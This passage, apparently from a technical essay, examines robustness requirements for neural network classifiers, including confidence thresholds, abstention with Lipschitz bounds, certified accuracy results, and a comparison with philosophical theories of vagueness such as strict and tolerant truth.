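To see how the zones can come apart, suppose that people agree on label 0 for every x below 0.42 and on label 1 for every x above 0.68, but disagree about the numbers from 0.42 to 0.68. The one-feature classifier, at ε = 0.1, treats four inputs as follows:

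| Input x | In the strip near the model's boundary? | In the concept's borderline region? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | no | the label is constant in the ball and people agree with it |
| 0.5 | no | yes | the label is constant in the ball, but people disagree about it |
| 0.62 | yes | yes | the label changes close to a case that people disagree about |
| 0.7 | yes | no | the label changes close to a clear case |

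Only the last row shows a plain defect. The usual adversarial example belongs in that row, because the photograph is clear and the model's boundary passes too close to it. The second row shows the opposite problem, which a robustness check can't detect. The classifier is locally robust at 0.5, but its label there is no better than the other label.

A robustness requirement should leave out the borderline region, because including it forces errors on clear cases. Suppose the engineer demands local robustness at every x from 0.42 to 0.68. By the chain argument, all these numbers must get the same label, and the balls at the two ends extend that label to everything from 0.32 to 0.78. The classifier is then wrong about the clear case 0.7 if the label is 0, or the clear case 0.4 if it is 1. Likewise, a classifier that must keep one label for every picture of the woman scooting has to change it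 among the pictures of her walking or riding, where people agree on the label.

Leaving out the borderline region makes the requirement consistent only if the region is wide enough. In the example, the clear cases of the two labels are more than 0.26 apart, so the requirement can be met at any radius up to 0.13. At ε = 0.1, a boundary anywhere from 0.52 to 0.58 would satisfy it. The trained boundary doesn't, because the classifier isn't locally robust at the clear cases between 0.68 and 0.7946. For a precise concept, which has no borderline region, the engineer must leave out some clear cases near the exact boundary.

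Requiring a classifier to be locally robust only at inputs that aren't within ε of its own boundary rules out no classifier. Even one that labels photographs at random meets this requirement, because the inputs left out are exactly those at which the classifier isn't locally robust, however many there are.

The circularity disappears if something other than the classifier determines which inputs the requirement covers. The share of test images that a verifier certifies is informative because people chose the images and their labels without consulting the network. Annotators could also identify the borderline region independently. For example, several annotators could label each photograph, and the engineer could require an unchanged label only around photographs on which they agree.

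### Requiring robustness only where the model is confident

Researchers who build verifiers have mostly avoided the need for annotators by requiring an unchanged label around every input that the network classifies with enough confidence. The confidence condition is needed because, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) explain in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, any classifier that uses two labels changes its label around some inputs near its boundary, where its confidence is low.

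Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define a network's confidence in a label as the score of that label minus the highest score of any other label. If the confidence is positive, the network gives the input that label. A network is δ-globally robust for a label if no permitted alteration changes the label of any possible input for which the network's confidence in that label is at least δ. A larger δ makes this easier to satisfy because fewer inputs reach that confidence. They therefore look for the smallest δ that works, which they call the minimal globally robust bound.

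For the one-feature classifier, the absolute value of the score can serve as the confidence. Changing x by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.0932, so any input whose score is further than this from zero keeps its label throughout the ball. A confidence threshold just above 0.0932 therefore guarantees an unchanged label at ε = 0.1, and it selects almost exactly the two cores. A neural network's score changes faster in some places than in others. A single threshold must be high enough for the place where the score changes fastest, so it usually excludes many inputs that are in a core.

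Unlike leaving out the strip, this isn't circular, because once the engineer has set δ, a network can fail the requirement by being confident right next to its boundary.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest safe threshold using two copies of the network, one given an input and the other an altered version of it. It searches for the most confident input whose label an alteration can change, and the smallest safe threshold is just above that confidence. Because the search can take very long, the tool keeps a lower and an upper bound on the answer and narrows the gap until it finishes or three hours pass.

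The table gives some of the results for handwritten digits, averaged over pairs of labels. Each threshold is a percentage of the highest confidence the network can reach for the label on any input. The last column gives the highest confidence the network reached on an image from the collection.

| Network | Alteration | Smallest safe threshold | Highest confidence on a real digit |
|---|---|---|---|
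| 100 neurons, trained against attacks | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| 100 neurons, trained against attacks | each pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| 550 neurons | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| 550 neurons | each pixel by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| 550 neurons | rotation by 10 degrees | 80–81% | 30% |
| 2,077 neurons | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% |

When the threshold is above the last column, the guarantee is true but typically covers no picture in the collection. This happens for the network of 550 neurons when each pixel may change by 0.1. When the picture rotates by 10 degrees, the threshold is far above the last column, although a person could easily read the rotated digit. The thresholds are high partly because the tool considers every possible input, including static that no camera would record. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that the search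 could be limited to meaningful images, but nobody has a formula for which images are meaningful.

The tool can also check a weaker requirement that forbids only certain changes of label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen suggest that a designer might accept an altered image of a dog being labeled a cat but not a truck. The confidence needed to rule out a mistake can vary widely with the mistake. When a black square covered the middle of the image, the network of 550 neurons could not mistake a five for a four once its confidence in the five exceeded 2, but it could mistake a five for a zero until its confidence exceeded 13.

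### Empty guarantees

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure confidence differently. They use the softmax formula to convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and take the highest as the confidence. For every pair of inputs within ε of each other, they require both inputs to have the same label if the network's confidence at the first is above a threshold κ. They implemented the check in the verifier Marabou.

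The main example is a network that sorts 1,000 credit applicants into good and bad risks. It has at most 50 neurons and is 71 per cent accurate. For confidence thresholds below 0.7, the tool found applicants with labels above the threshold that a small change would reverse. Above 0.75, it proved that no such applicants exist at any distance tested, from 0.001 to 1. A binary search found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds.

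The proof at a distance of 1 may cover no applicants. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, any two possible applicants are within that distance of each other, so an applicant with confidence above 0.75 would have to share a label with all the others. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both labels. So if the features do have this scale, no possible applicant has confidence above 0.75.

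Athavale and colleagues warn that a network with low confidence can be "vacuously safe" under their definition. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, since its confidence should match its accuracy. That is fair, but it doesn't help a reader tell an empty guarantee from a useful one. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) offers a simple remedy by also reporting, for each threshold it finds, whether any valid input reaches that confidence. On census data used to predict income, no valid input did when the permitted changes were large. On a five-class version of the task, some did, at least for some of the trained networks.

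Softmax also makes the check harder, because Marabou can't handle its exponentials exactly. The tool uses an approximation whose error grows with the number of labels. According to the paper's formula, the error is essentially zero for two labels, about 0.17 for three and a third for five. For ten labels it would be a half, so certifying a digit classifier at a confidence of 0.95 would require running the check at 0.45. The tool is therefore limited to networks with two to five outputs.

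*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses a weaker definition, which two nearby inputs violate only if they have different labels and the network is confident about both. Under the older definition, from Athavale and colleagues, nearby inputs with different labels are a violation even if the network is confident about only one of them. Every confident input is then in a core, so confident inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Under the newer definition they only have to be more than ε apart, and the space between them can contain inputs that get either label with low confidence. For the one-feature classifier at ε = 0.1, a threshold of 0.06 on the score satisfies the newer definition but not the older one, which needs 0.0932.

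### A language for requirements

Both of these definitions quantify over all inputs. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, return to balls around chosen images but let the engineer choose what must hold inside the ball. The engineer can specify any combination of linear inequalities between the network's scores, using "and", "or" and "not". Ordinary local robustness is one such combination, because it requires the original label to score higher than every other label.

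Confidence isn't linear, but the gap between the two highest scores can be used in its place. For a threshold of 80 per cent, the gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If the gap is smaller than this, the confidence is below 80 per cent. A gap of 1.39 or more doesn't guarantee 80 per cent confidence, because other labels may also have high scores. With ten labels, the confidence can be as low as 31 per cent at a gap of 1.39. A proof in this system is therefore reliable, but a reported counterexample may have a confidence well below the threshold.

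The grammar can express several requirements:

- *Relaxed robustness* allows a different label inside the ball if the network's confidence in it is below a threshold.
- *Strong robustness* applies when the network is confident about the original image. It requires the label to stay the same and the confidence in it to stay above a second threshold.
- *Smoothness* limits how far the confidence in the original label may move up or down.

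Relaxed robustness puts the condition on the altered image, whereas Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen put it on the original. In one example, a network called a photograph a horse with 85.64 per cent confidence, but called an altered version a deer with 24.13 per cent. The alteration changed no brightness value by more than 16/255. Ordinary local robustness fails for this photograph, but relaxed robustness with a threshold of 80 per cent holds, because the verifier established that every wrong label in the ball has low confidence. That may satisfy a designer whose system can ask for a second picture, but it doesn't help a car that must act on each label as it comes.

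Afzal and colleagues convert each requirement into a few extra layers at the end of the network, so that existing verifiers can check it without modification. They tested this on 8,870 problems, with networks of up to about 13 million activation units. As they raised the threshold for relaxed robustness from 0 to 95 per cent, the verifier proved more cases and found fewer counterexamples, as expected, since a higher threshold makes the requirement weaker.

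Some of their requirements concern sets of labels instead of confidence. One requires the two or three highest-scoring labels to stay the same, in any order. Another lets the engineer list groups of labels within which a change is acceptable. In one comparison, the verifier found counterexamples to ordinary robustness in 15.7 per cent of problems and to the version with acceptable groups in 11.39 per cent. However, it proved the version with groups in only 58.99 per cent of problems, compared with 71.65 per cent for ordinary robustness, because it ran out of time more than twice as often.

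### Confident about a borderline case

All these methods use confidence to decide which inputs should have a constant label. But the network produces the confidence, and it need not be low where people disagree. Athavale and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that confidence is relatively low at a decision boundary. That assumption is about the model's boundary, so even if it holds, the network may still be confident about pictures that are borderline for people but far from that boundary.

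The one-feature classifier shows how loosely the two are connected. Converted by softmax, its score gives a confidence of 0.656 at x = 0 and less at every other number up to 1. A threshold of 0.75 therefore covers no input, and the guarantee is empty. Multiplying the score by 100 changes no labels and leaves the cores where they were, but it raises the confidence above 0.75 at every input more than 0.012 from the boundary, so the requirement fails. The smallest threshold that works at ε = 0.1 rises from about 0.523 to 0.9999. The rescaled classifier also gives a confidence of almost 1 at x = 0.5, which lies in the region where people were assumed to disagree.

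The confidence of real networks can be just as high. Afzal and colleagues report that the network's confidence was 100 per cent for every original image in their traffic-sign problems. A confidence threshold can't separate clear signs from doubtful ones if the network's confidence is the same for all of them.

Training on street scenes could produce the same effect for the woman with the bicycle. If annotators consistently follow the rule about one foot on the ground, the training data will contain many similar pictures with the same label and no sign of doubt, and the network may become confident about them. Under a confidence-based requirement, the label would then have to stay constant around pictures of her scooting, although a court would label some of those pictures differently.

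The opposite mistake can occur when a network has low confidence in a clear photograph of a pedestrian, perhaps because the training data contained few people dressed like her. The requirement then allows a change of label that no person would accept. The requirement constrains a network less as the number of such photographs grows.

Athavale and colleagues leave the problem to research on calibration, which tries to make confidence match accuracy. About 80 per cent of the labels that a calibrated network gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Calibration would help with clear photographs, but it needs correct labels, and a borderline picture doesn't have one. One could instead train the network to match the share of annotators who choose each label, so if six out of ten choose "pedestrian" for a picture, that label should get a confidence of 0.6. This requires several people's answers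 for each picture, which a collection such as EuroCity Persons doesn't record.

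## How does a third verdict make the requirement satisfiable everywhere?

A classifier that may decline to label an input can meet a robustness requirement at every possible input, provided that declining doesn't count as a change of label. The engineer then doesn't have to decide in advance which inputs the requirement covers. Leino and colleagues add an output for this purpose, written ⊥, and a classifier that returns ⊥ abstains. Two outputs match, in their sense, if they are the same label or if at least one of them is ⊥. A classifier F then has global robustness with abstention, at radius ε, when the following holds:

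for all x₁ and x₂: if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, then F(x₁) matches F(x₂).

This differs from robustness everywhere only in the last part, where "matches" replaces "equals". It forbids two inputs within ε of each other from having different labels and allows everything else.

### Why the chain stops

The chain proof relied on equality being transitive. If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, so the last picture had to get the same label as the first, "pedestrian". Matching isn't transitive. "Pedestrian" matches ⊥, and ⊥ matches "not pedestrian", but "pedestrian" doesn't match "not pedestrian". Every pair of neighboring pictures can therefore meet the requirement even when the first and last pictures have different labels.

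If steps of at most ε lead from an input labelled "pedestrian" to one labelled "not pedestrian", the classifier must abstain (⊥) on at least one input between them. Otherwise, matching would be the same as equality and, by the old proof, both ends would have the same label.

Smaller steps don't reduce the zone of abstention to a single picture. The first picture labelled "not pedestrian" and the last picture before it labelled "pedestrian" must be more than ε apart, and every picture between them receives ⊥. If ε is 8 brightness levels and each step changes each pixel by at most one level, the classifier has to abstain on at least eight pictures in a row.

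⊥ differs from an ordinary extra label such as "unknown object" because the new requirement has an exception for it. The chain proof, applied to all three outputs, shows that the output must still change abruptly from "pedestrian" to ⊥ at some link. A car that brakes whenever its classifier abstains will therefore brake for one picture and not for another that looks almost identical.

### Adding a score for ⊥

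Leino and colleagues turn an ordinary network into one that abstains by adding one more score, which requires a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by some distance changes the function's value by at most K times that distance. The score of the one-feature classifier has K = 0.93199. For a network, they get an upper bound on K by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If three layers can stretch distances by factors of at most 2, 1 and 3, the whole network can stretch them by a factor of at most 6.

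Let j be the label with the highest score at an input x, and let yⱼ be that score. Somewhere in the perturbation ball, yⱼ could fall by as much as Kⱼε while the score of a rival label i rises by as much as Kᵢε. The new score allows for both:

y⊥ = the largest value, over all rivals i, of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

The modified classifier returns the highest-scoring label if its score is greater than y⊥, and otherwise abstains. By the paper's Theorem 1, whenever it returns a label at x, the original network returns the same label and is locally robust at x with radius ε.

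1. If the modified classifier returns j, then yⱼ is greater than y⊥. So yⱼ − Kⱼε is greater than yᵢ + Kᵢε for every rival i.
2. At any x′ within ε of x, the score of rival i is at most yᵢ + Kᵢε.
3. At the same x′, the score of j is at least yⱼ − Kⱼε.
4. So j still has the highest score at x′, and the original network's label there is j.

The check takes almost no compute because the engineer computes the bounds only once, after training. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second. Randomized smoothing, a rival method that classifies each picture by majority vote over many noisy copies, took more than ten hours. Its guarantee also holds only with high probability.

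### Why half the radius is enough

By Theorem 2, if y⊥ is computed with ε/2 instead of ε, the modified classifier is globally robust with abstention at radius ε. The proof reuses the midpoint argument about robust cores. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart. If the classifier abstains on either, their outputs count as matching. Otherwise, by Theorem 1, the original network is locally robust at both with radius ε/2, so each lies in a robust core for that radius. Cores of different labels are more than ε apart, twice that radius, so x₁ and x₂ must have the same label.

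An attacker who can move an input by ε can therefore change a label to an abstention but not to another label. Keeping the label unchanged would require certifying at the full ε.

The same conversion works without Lipschitz bounds. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) look for a region of the input space where a classifier is locally robust, which they call stable. The new classifier keeps the old label inside this region and abstains outside it. If two inputs in the region are within ε of each other, each lies in the other's perturbation ball, so they have the same label. This proof needs no midpoint, so it also covers inputs on a grid where some midpoints are missing. But it uses stability at the full radius, so the classifier may abstain about twice as widely as necessary.

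Calzavara and colleagues apply the idea to decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests such as "is this feature at most 10?". Finding the exact stable region for many trees that vote together can take exponentially long, so they compute a smaller region that is certainly stable. The guarantee still holds, but the classifier abstains more often.

### The one-feature classifier

We can apply the construction to the one-feature classifier by giving label 1 the score 0.93199x − 0.64736 and label 0 the constant score 0. For global robustness with abstention at ε = 0.1, we certify at 0.05, so the higher score must lead by more than 0.93199 × 0.05, or about 0.0466.

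| Input x | Score of label 1 | Lead of the higher score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.275 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.181 | 0.181 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.088 | 0.088 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.005 | 0.005 | ⊥ |
| 0.8 | +0.098 | 0.098 | 1 |

The classifier abstains on inputs from 0.6446 to 0.7446, inclusive. This interval is 0.1 wide, so no step of 0.1 can cross it. The classifier labels the training points 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 correctly and abstains on 0.7.

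The classifier fails to label 0.7 correctly because of where training put the boundary. If the boundary were at 0.55, it would abstain between 0.5 and 0.6 and label all five training points correctly.

The zone of abstention follows the model's boundary, not the concept's borderline region. The classifier labels 0.5, where people were assumed to disagree, and abstains on 0.7, where they agree. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, point out that a certificate for a wrong label guarantees only that the label stays wrong nearby.

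### Coverage

Leino and colleagues note that a classifier that always abstains has global robustness with abstention at every radius. A less obvious cheat is to label the five training points correctly and abstain on every other number. This classifier meets the requirement at any radius below 0.3, the distance from 0.4 to 0.7, and scores perfectly on its training data, but it is useless for new inputs.

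A claim of global robustness therefore means little without the classifier's coverage, the share of inputs to which it gives a label. Engineers should measure coverage on inputs they didn't use to build the classifier, and report accuracy too, since a classifier that labels every input a pedestrian has full coverage. The one-feature classifier covers 80 per cent of its training points and labels all of those correctly.

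The guarantee holds for every input, but the share of inputs that the classifier labels depends on the sample. Calzavara and colleagues warn that a classifier might be correct and stable on 70 per cent of one test set but only 40 per cent of another, even though both represent the same source. After conversion, it would label those shares correctly and either abstain on the remaining inputs or mislabel them.

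Ordinarily trained networks come close to the trivial case because their Lipschitz bounds are so large that y⊥ is nearly always the highest score. Leino and colleagues avoid this by training the network with ⊥ as an extra label that is never correct, so training penalises abstention and pushes the bounds down. On CIFAR-10, their network's bound was 15.8, several orders of magnitude below that of an ordinary network.

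Even this bound is too cautious. The largest rate of change they could find was 11.0, about 70 per cent of the bound, and using it instead would have raised the share of test images both correctly classified and certified from 58 to 64 per cent. So the model abstains on some inputs that are not especially close to its boundary, only because the bound is loose.

Abstaining lets a classifier label data that lie closer together, because differently labelled inputs have to be only more than ε apart instead of more than 2ε. The two closest MNIST training images with different labels are too close together for local robustness at a radius of 0.4, but a classifier that abstains between them can label both correctly and meet the new requirement at that radius. However, if people give different labels to a digit and an altered version within 0.4 of it, the classifier has to abstain on or mislabel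 at least one of the two.

### What a wider zone costs

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that enlarging a classifier's zone of abstention raises its nominal error and lowers its adversarial error, however the engineer chooses the zone. The nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels wrongly or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it labels wrongly without abstaining. The proof assumes two classes of inputs with known probabilities and a classifier whose boundary is fixed.

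The proof shows that widening the abstention zone raises the nominal error by the probability that an unaltered input falls in the added part and would otherwise have been labeled correctly. Widening also lowers the adversarial error by the probability that an altered input falls there and would otherwise have been labeled incorrectly. An engineer who can accept only a limited rise in nominal error should therefore widen the zone where each extra abstention prevents the most adversarial errors.

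In the theorem, both changes are strict, which requires some inputs to fall in the added part. With the boundary at 0.55, abstaining from 0.5 to 0.6 loses none of the five training points, because none lies there. The theorem also keeps the boundary fixed, so it doesn't rule out a better boundary that reduces both errors. The loss from abstaining therefore depends mainly on how many inputs lie near the model's boundary. It might be small for a collection of clear photographs but large at a junction where many people get on and off bicycles.

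Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, give a formula for this cost when the classifier abstains within a distance γ of its boundary. For each labelled example, they take its distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if the classifier labels it wrongly. Let S(t) be the share of examples for which this number is below t. Then:

natural error = S(γ)

adversarial error ≤ S(ε − γ)

Natural error is the same as Al Makdah's nominal error. Adversarial error is the share of examples that a change smaller than ε can move to a wrong label. Without abstention, γ is 0, natural error is S(0), and adversarial error is S(ε). If the classifier abstains within the full ε, these values swap. Theorem 2 uses γ = ε/2, which makes both errors S(ε/2).

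The formula shows a weakness in the requirement. The table applies the formula to the five training points, using the trained boundary and ε = 0.1.

| Abstains within | Zone of abstention | Natural error | Adversarial error | Effect of moving 0.7 down to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | label 1 becomes label 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.6446 to 0.7446 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | ⊥ becomes label 0 |
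| 0.1 | 0.5946 to 0.7946 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | ⊥ stays ⊥ |

The second row meets global robustness with abstention at 0.1, but it is the worst of the three on these points. The classifier abstains on 0.7, and a small change produces a wrong label. The requirement permits this because ⊥ matches every label, so the requirement protects only the inputs that the classifier labels. If a network abstains on a clear photograph of a pedestrian, a little noise could make it output "cyclist". Abstaining within the full ε prevents this for every input that the original classifier labels correctly, because any altered version that the original classifier would mislabel is then inside the abstention zone.

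Distance from the boundary is hard to compute for a neural network, so Laidlaw and Feizi estimate it by attacking each input. If the attack changes the label within γ, the classifier abstains. This is slow, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no label change exists within γ. They also trained networks to classify and abstain together, which lowered both kinds of error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These networks usually abstained on pure noise, which an ordinary classifier has to assign to a class.

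### An attack that only abstention can stop

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that abstention is necessary against a different kind of attack. They let the attacker change the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final scores, which they call the feature space. Since a tiny change to a picture can move these numbers a long way, the attacker can move them any distance, but only in random directions. The proof assumes that the correct label stays the same.

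A classifier that always gives a label then fails the requirement for at least one class. It divides all of feature space among its labels, so in a ball much larger than the spread of the data, at least one label fills no more than half the volume. For nearly every example of that class, a random direction therefore leads to a wrong label with a probability of almost one half. Moving or bending the boundary to protect that class only leaves another class unprotected.

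Balcan and colleagues then consider a classifier that finds the nearest training example, copies its label if the distance is less than a threshold τ, and abstains otherwise. To get a wrong label, the attacker now has to move the input to within τ of a training example of another class, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, moving in a random direction almost never does this. If the attacker has one random direction, the probability of a wrong label is at most about m(cτ/r)ⁿ⁻¹, where m is the number of training examples, r is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of another class, n is the number of dimensions, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This bound requires τ to be much smaller than r.

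This result shows the same difficulty even though the attacker's change has no size limit and so isn't confined to a perturbation ball. The difficulty arises because a classifier that always answers has to label the empty space between and beyond the data. A smaller τ makes wrong labels rarer but abstentions more common, including on ordinary inputs that lie far from the training examples.

### Detecting an attack and resisting it

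Florian Tramèr, the first author of the study of altered digits, has argued that recognising an altered input and labelling it correctly are nearly equally hard if the detector's radius is twice the classifier's, though engineers sometimes hope that recognising it will be much easier. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe his argument as a theoretical reduction whose construction requires too much computation to deploy.

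Suppose a classifier D can abstain, labels an input x correctly, and gives no wrong label when x is changed by up to ε. We can use D to build a classifier that never abstains near x. Given an input z, the new classifier searches the ball of radius ε/2 around z for any input that D labels, and returns that label.

1. Suppose that z is within ε/2 of x. Then x is in the ball around z, so the search finds at least one labelled input.
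2. Any labelled input w that it finds is within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x.
3. D gives w either the correct label or ⊥. Since w has a label, it is the correct one.
4. So the new classifier is correct throughout the ball of radius ε/2 around x.

On the one-feature classifier, this search restores the labels that abstention removed, except at the boundary point. At 0.66, where the modified classifier abstains, the search covers 0.61 to 0.71. The only labelled numbers in that range are below 0.6446 and have label 0. At 0.70, it covers 0.65 to 0.75, where the only labelled numbers are above 0.7446 and have label 1.

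Conversely, Theorem 2 turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into one that can abstain and is robust at ε. A claim to detect every attack at ε implies that a classifier with the same accuracy exists at ε/2. If that accuracy is far above what researchers have achieved at ε/2, the claim deserves suspicion. The implied classifier may be too slow to use, because it might have to search every image in a ball, so detection may still be easier in practice.

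Zhang and colleagues try to make detection practical for already trained networks. If a small alteration changes an input's label, the altered input must be near the boundary, so the gap between its two highest scores must be small. Their detector refuses inputs with a small gap. If the network has a proven Lipschitz bound, the detector catches every successful attack within the radius.

For ordinary networks, an estimate made around each input replaces the bound, so the proof covers only some attacks. In tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors refused every successful attack, but the proof covered only 62 to 82 per cent of them.

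The share of unaltered images that the detectors refuse varies widely. On a vision transformer, at a Euclidean radius of 0.1, they refused 3.6 per cent of unaltered images and caught every attack in the tests. On a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.5, one detector refused 93.6 per cent. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images, the detector refused 32.2 per cent and still caught at least 99 per cent of attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to a refusal with a safe stop, but a car that stopped for a third of ordinary images could hardly drive.

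### Certified accuracy today

Researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly and can certify at a stated radius. If the network abstains whenever it can't certify, this is the share of inputs it labels correctly. Subtracting it from the network's accuracy without abstention gives the share of inputs that lose a correct label because of abstention.

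In 2021, Leino and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 95.7 per cent on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, 62.8 per cent on MNIST at 1.58, and 58.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. They considered the MNIST results the best yet achieved by any method with a non-probabilistic guarantee. A concurrent method slightly exceeded their CIFAR-10 result.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) give more recent figures in *LipNeXt*. Their network's layers can never increase the distance between two inputs, so they don't need to estimate a bound afterwards. The table compares it with the 2021 network and with BRONet, a 2025 network whose results they reprint. All figures are for a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

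| Collection | Network | Year | Accuracy without abstention | Certified accuracy | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Leino and colleagues | 2021 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 2025 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 8.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 2025 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 8.4 points |
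| ImageNet | BRONet | 2025 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 11.6 points |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8 points |

The comparison isn't perfectly even. The newer networks, except LipNeXt on ImageNet, also trained on AI-generated images. LipNeXt is also far larger than BRONet, with 512 million parameters on CIFAR-10 compared with BRONet's 68 million.

By Theorem 2, a network that labels an input only when it can certify the label at radius 36/255, and otherwise abstains, is globally robust with abstention at 72/255. LipNeXt can therefore meet that requirement at every input while correctly labelling 81.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images. To meet the requirement at 36/255, it would need to certify only at 18/255, so it would correctly label between 81.7 and 92.7 per cent of the images.

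The radius of 36/255 is tiny, since a Euclidean change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by about two thirds of one brightness level. The usual change of 8 levels at every value has a Euclidean size of about 1.7, twelve times as large. When the radius is tripled from 36/255 to 108/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 55.8 per cent. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate version for a radius of 1. It labelled 41.0 per cent of the test images correctly without abstention and could certify 22.4 per cent, so it would lose nearly half of its correct labels by abstaining.

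## Which theory of vagueness does the three-valued requirement match?

The three-valued requirement, global robustness with abstention, has the same form as a principle that some philosophers accept in place of tolerance. Tolerance requires anyone who calls one person tall to also call another person tall if the difference in their heights is too small to see. The weaker principle requires only that they not call the second person short. Robert van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness, Tolerance and Non-Transitive Entailment*, attributes it to the philosophers Stewart Shapiro and Diana Raffman, who hold that some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly short.

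His example has three people in a row, each similar in height to the next. The tallest is tall, the shortest is short, and the one in the middle is neither. The weaker principle holds for every pair of neighbours. Tolerance fails because the tallest is tall but the middle person, who is similar in height, isn't. On this account, the sorites argument is valid, but not all of its premises are true. People accept the untrue premises because they confuse them with the weaker principle, which is true. If "similar" means "within ε" and "neither" means ⊥, the weaker principle is the abstention requirement.

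Suppose that, in a version of the woman's journey, everyone agrees that pictures 1 to 400 show a pedestrian and pictures 601 to 1,000 a cyclist, and that the 200 in between are borderline. Suppose also that the radius ε covers one step along the series but not two. A classifier that labels pictures "pedestrian" up to a certain point, abstains on one picture, and labels the rest "cyclist" then meets the requirement, whether it abstains on picture 450 or picture 550. Those two classifiers disagree about picture 500, which suits the account, since Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, holds that a competent speaker can go either way in some cases. But the requirement doesn't involve the meaning of the labels, so a classifier that abstains only on picture 200 also meets it, even though it labels 200 clear pictures of a pedestrian "cyclist".

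### Strict and tolerant truth

Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2012), in *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, a paper that van Rooij co-wrote, keep the tolerance principle itself and change the logic. They imagine a man called John who has to draw a line, as best he can, between the tall and the not tall. Later he may adjust his verdict on any one person. If somebody just below the line looks about as tall as somebody above it, John may call that person tall after all. This leads to two notions of truth for a predicate P, both based on the line:

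- x is strictly P if everything similar to x is on the P side of the line.
- x is tolerantly P if at least one thing similar to x is on the P side of the line.

Everything is similar to itself, so anything strictly P is on the P side, and anything on the P side is tolerantly P. Similarity is symmetric but need not be transitive. An object is a borderline case if it is tolerantly but not strictly P.

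For a classifier, let "P" mean "f gives the label A" and "similar" mean "within ε". Then x is strictly A if every input within ε of x has the label A, so the strictly A inputs are the robust core of A. At ε = 0.1, the one-feature classifier makes a number strictly 0 if it is below 0.5946 and tolerantly 0 if it is below 0.7946. The training point 0.7 has label 1 but is also tolerantly 0, because 0.65 is within 0.1 of it and has label 0. The borderline cases are the numbers in the strip around the boundary.

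We can now check the claim that if x is strictly A, its neighbours are at least tolerantly A.

1. Suppose that x is strictly A and that x′ is within ε of x.
2. Then x′ has the label A, by the definition of "strictly".
3. Since x′ is within ε of itself, at least one input within ε of x′ has the label A. So x′ is tolerantly A.

The claim holds for every classifier, including one that labels inputs at random, so it would be useless as a test. A stronger claim also holds. Since x′ has the label A, anything within ε of x′ is tolerantly A too, even if it is two steps from x. Cobreros and colleagues prove that two steps is the limit. Suppose a, b, c and d are in a row, and only a and b are P. Then a is strictly P, but d, three steps away, is not even tolerantly P, because neither d nor its only neighbour, c, is P.

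The second step turns the claim into a useful requirement with the midpoint argument that Leino and colleagues use for their abstaining networks. If "similar" means "within ε/2", any input within ε of a strict pedestrian can be reached from it in two steps of at most ε/2, so it is at least tolerantly a pedestrian. It can't also be strictly a cyclist, so a classifier that reports only strictly true labels, and ⊥ elsewhere, never reports "cyclist" for that input.

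Cobreros and colleagues can define nine notions of valid argument in their models, and they prefer the one on which strictly true premises guarantee a conclusion that is at least tolerantly true. Modus ponens and the tolerance principle are both valid in this sense, but valid arguments can't always be chained together, because a conclusion that is only tolerantly true can't be a premise of the next argument. The chain stops for the same reason with robust cores, since a member of a core may have neighbours outside it.

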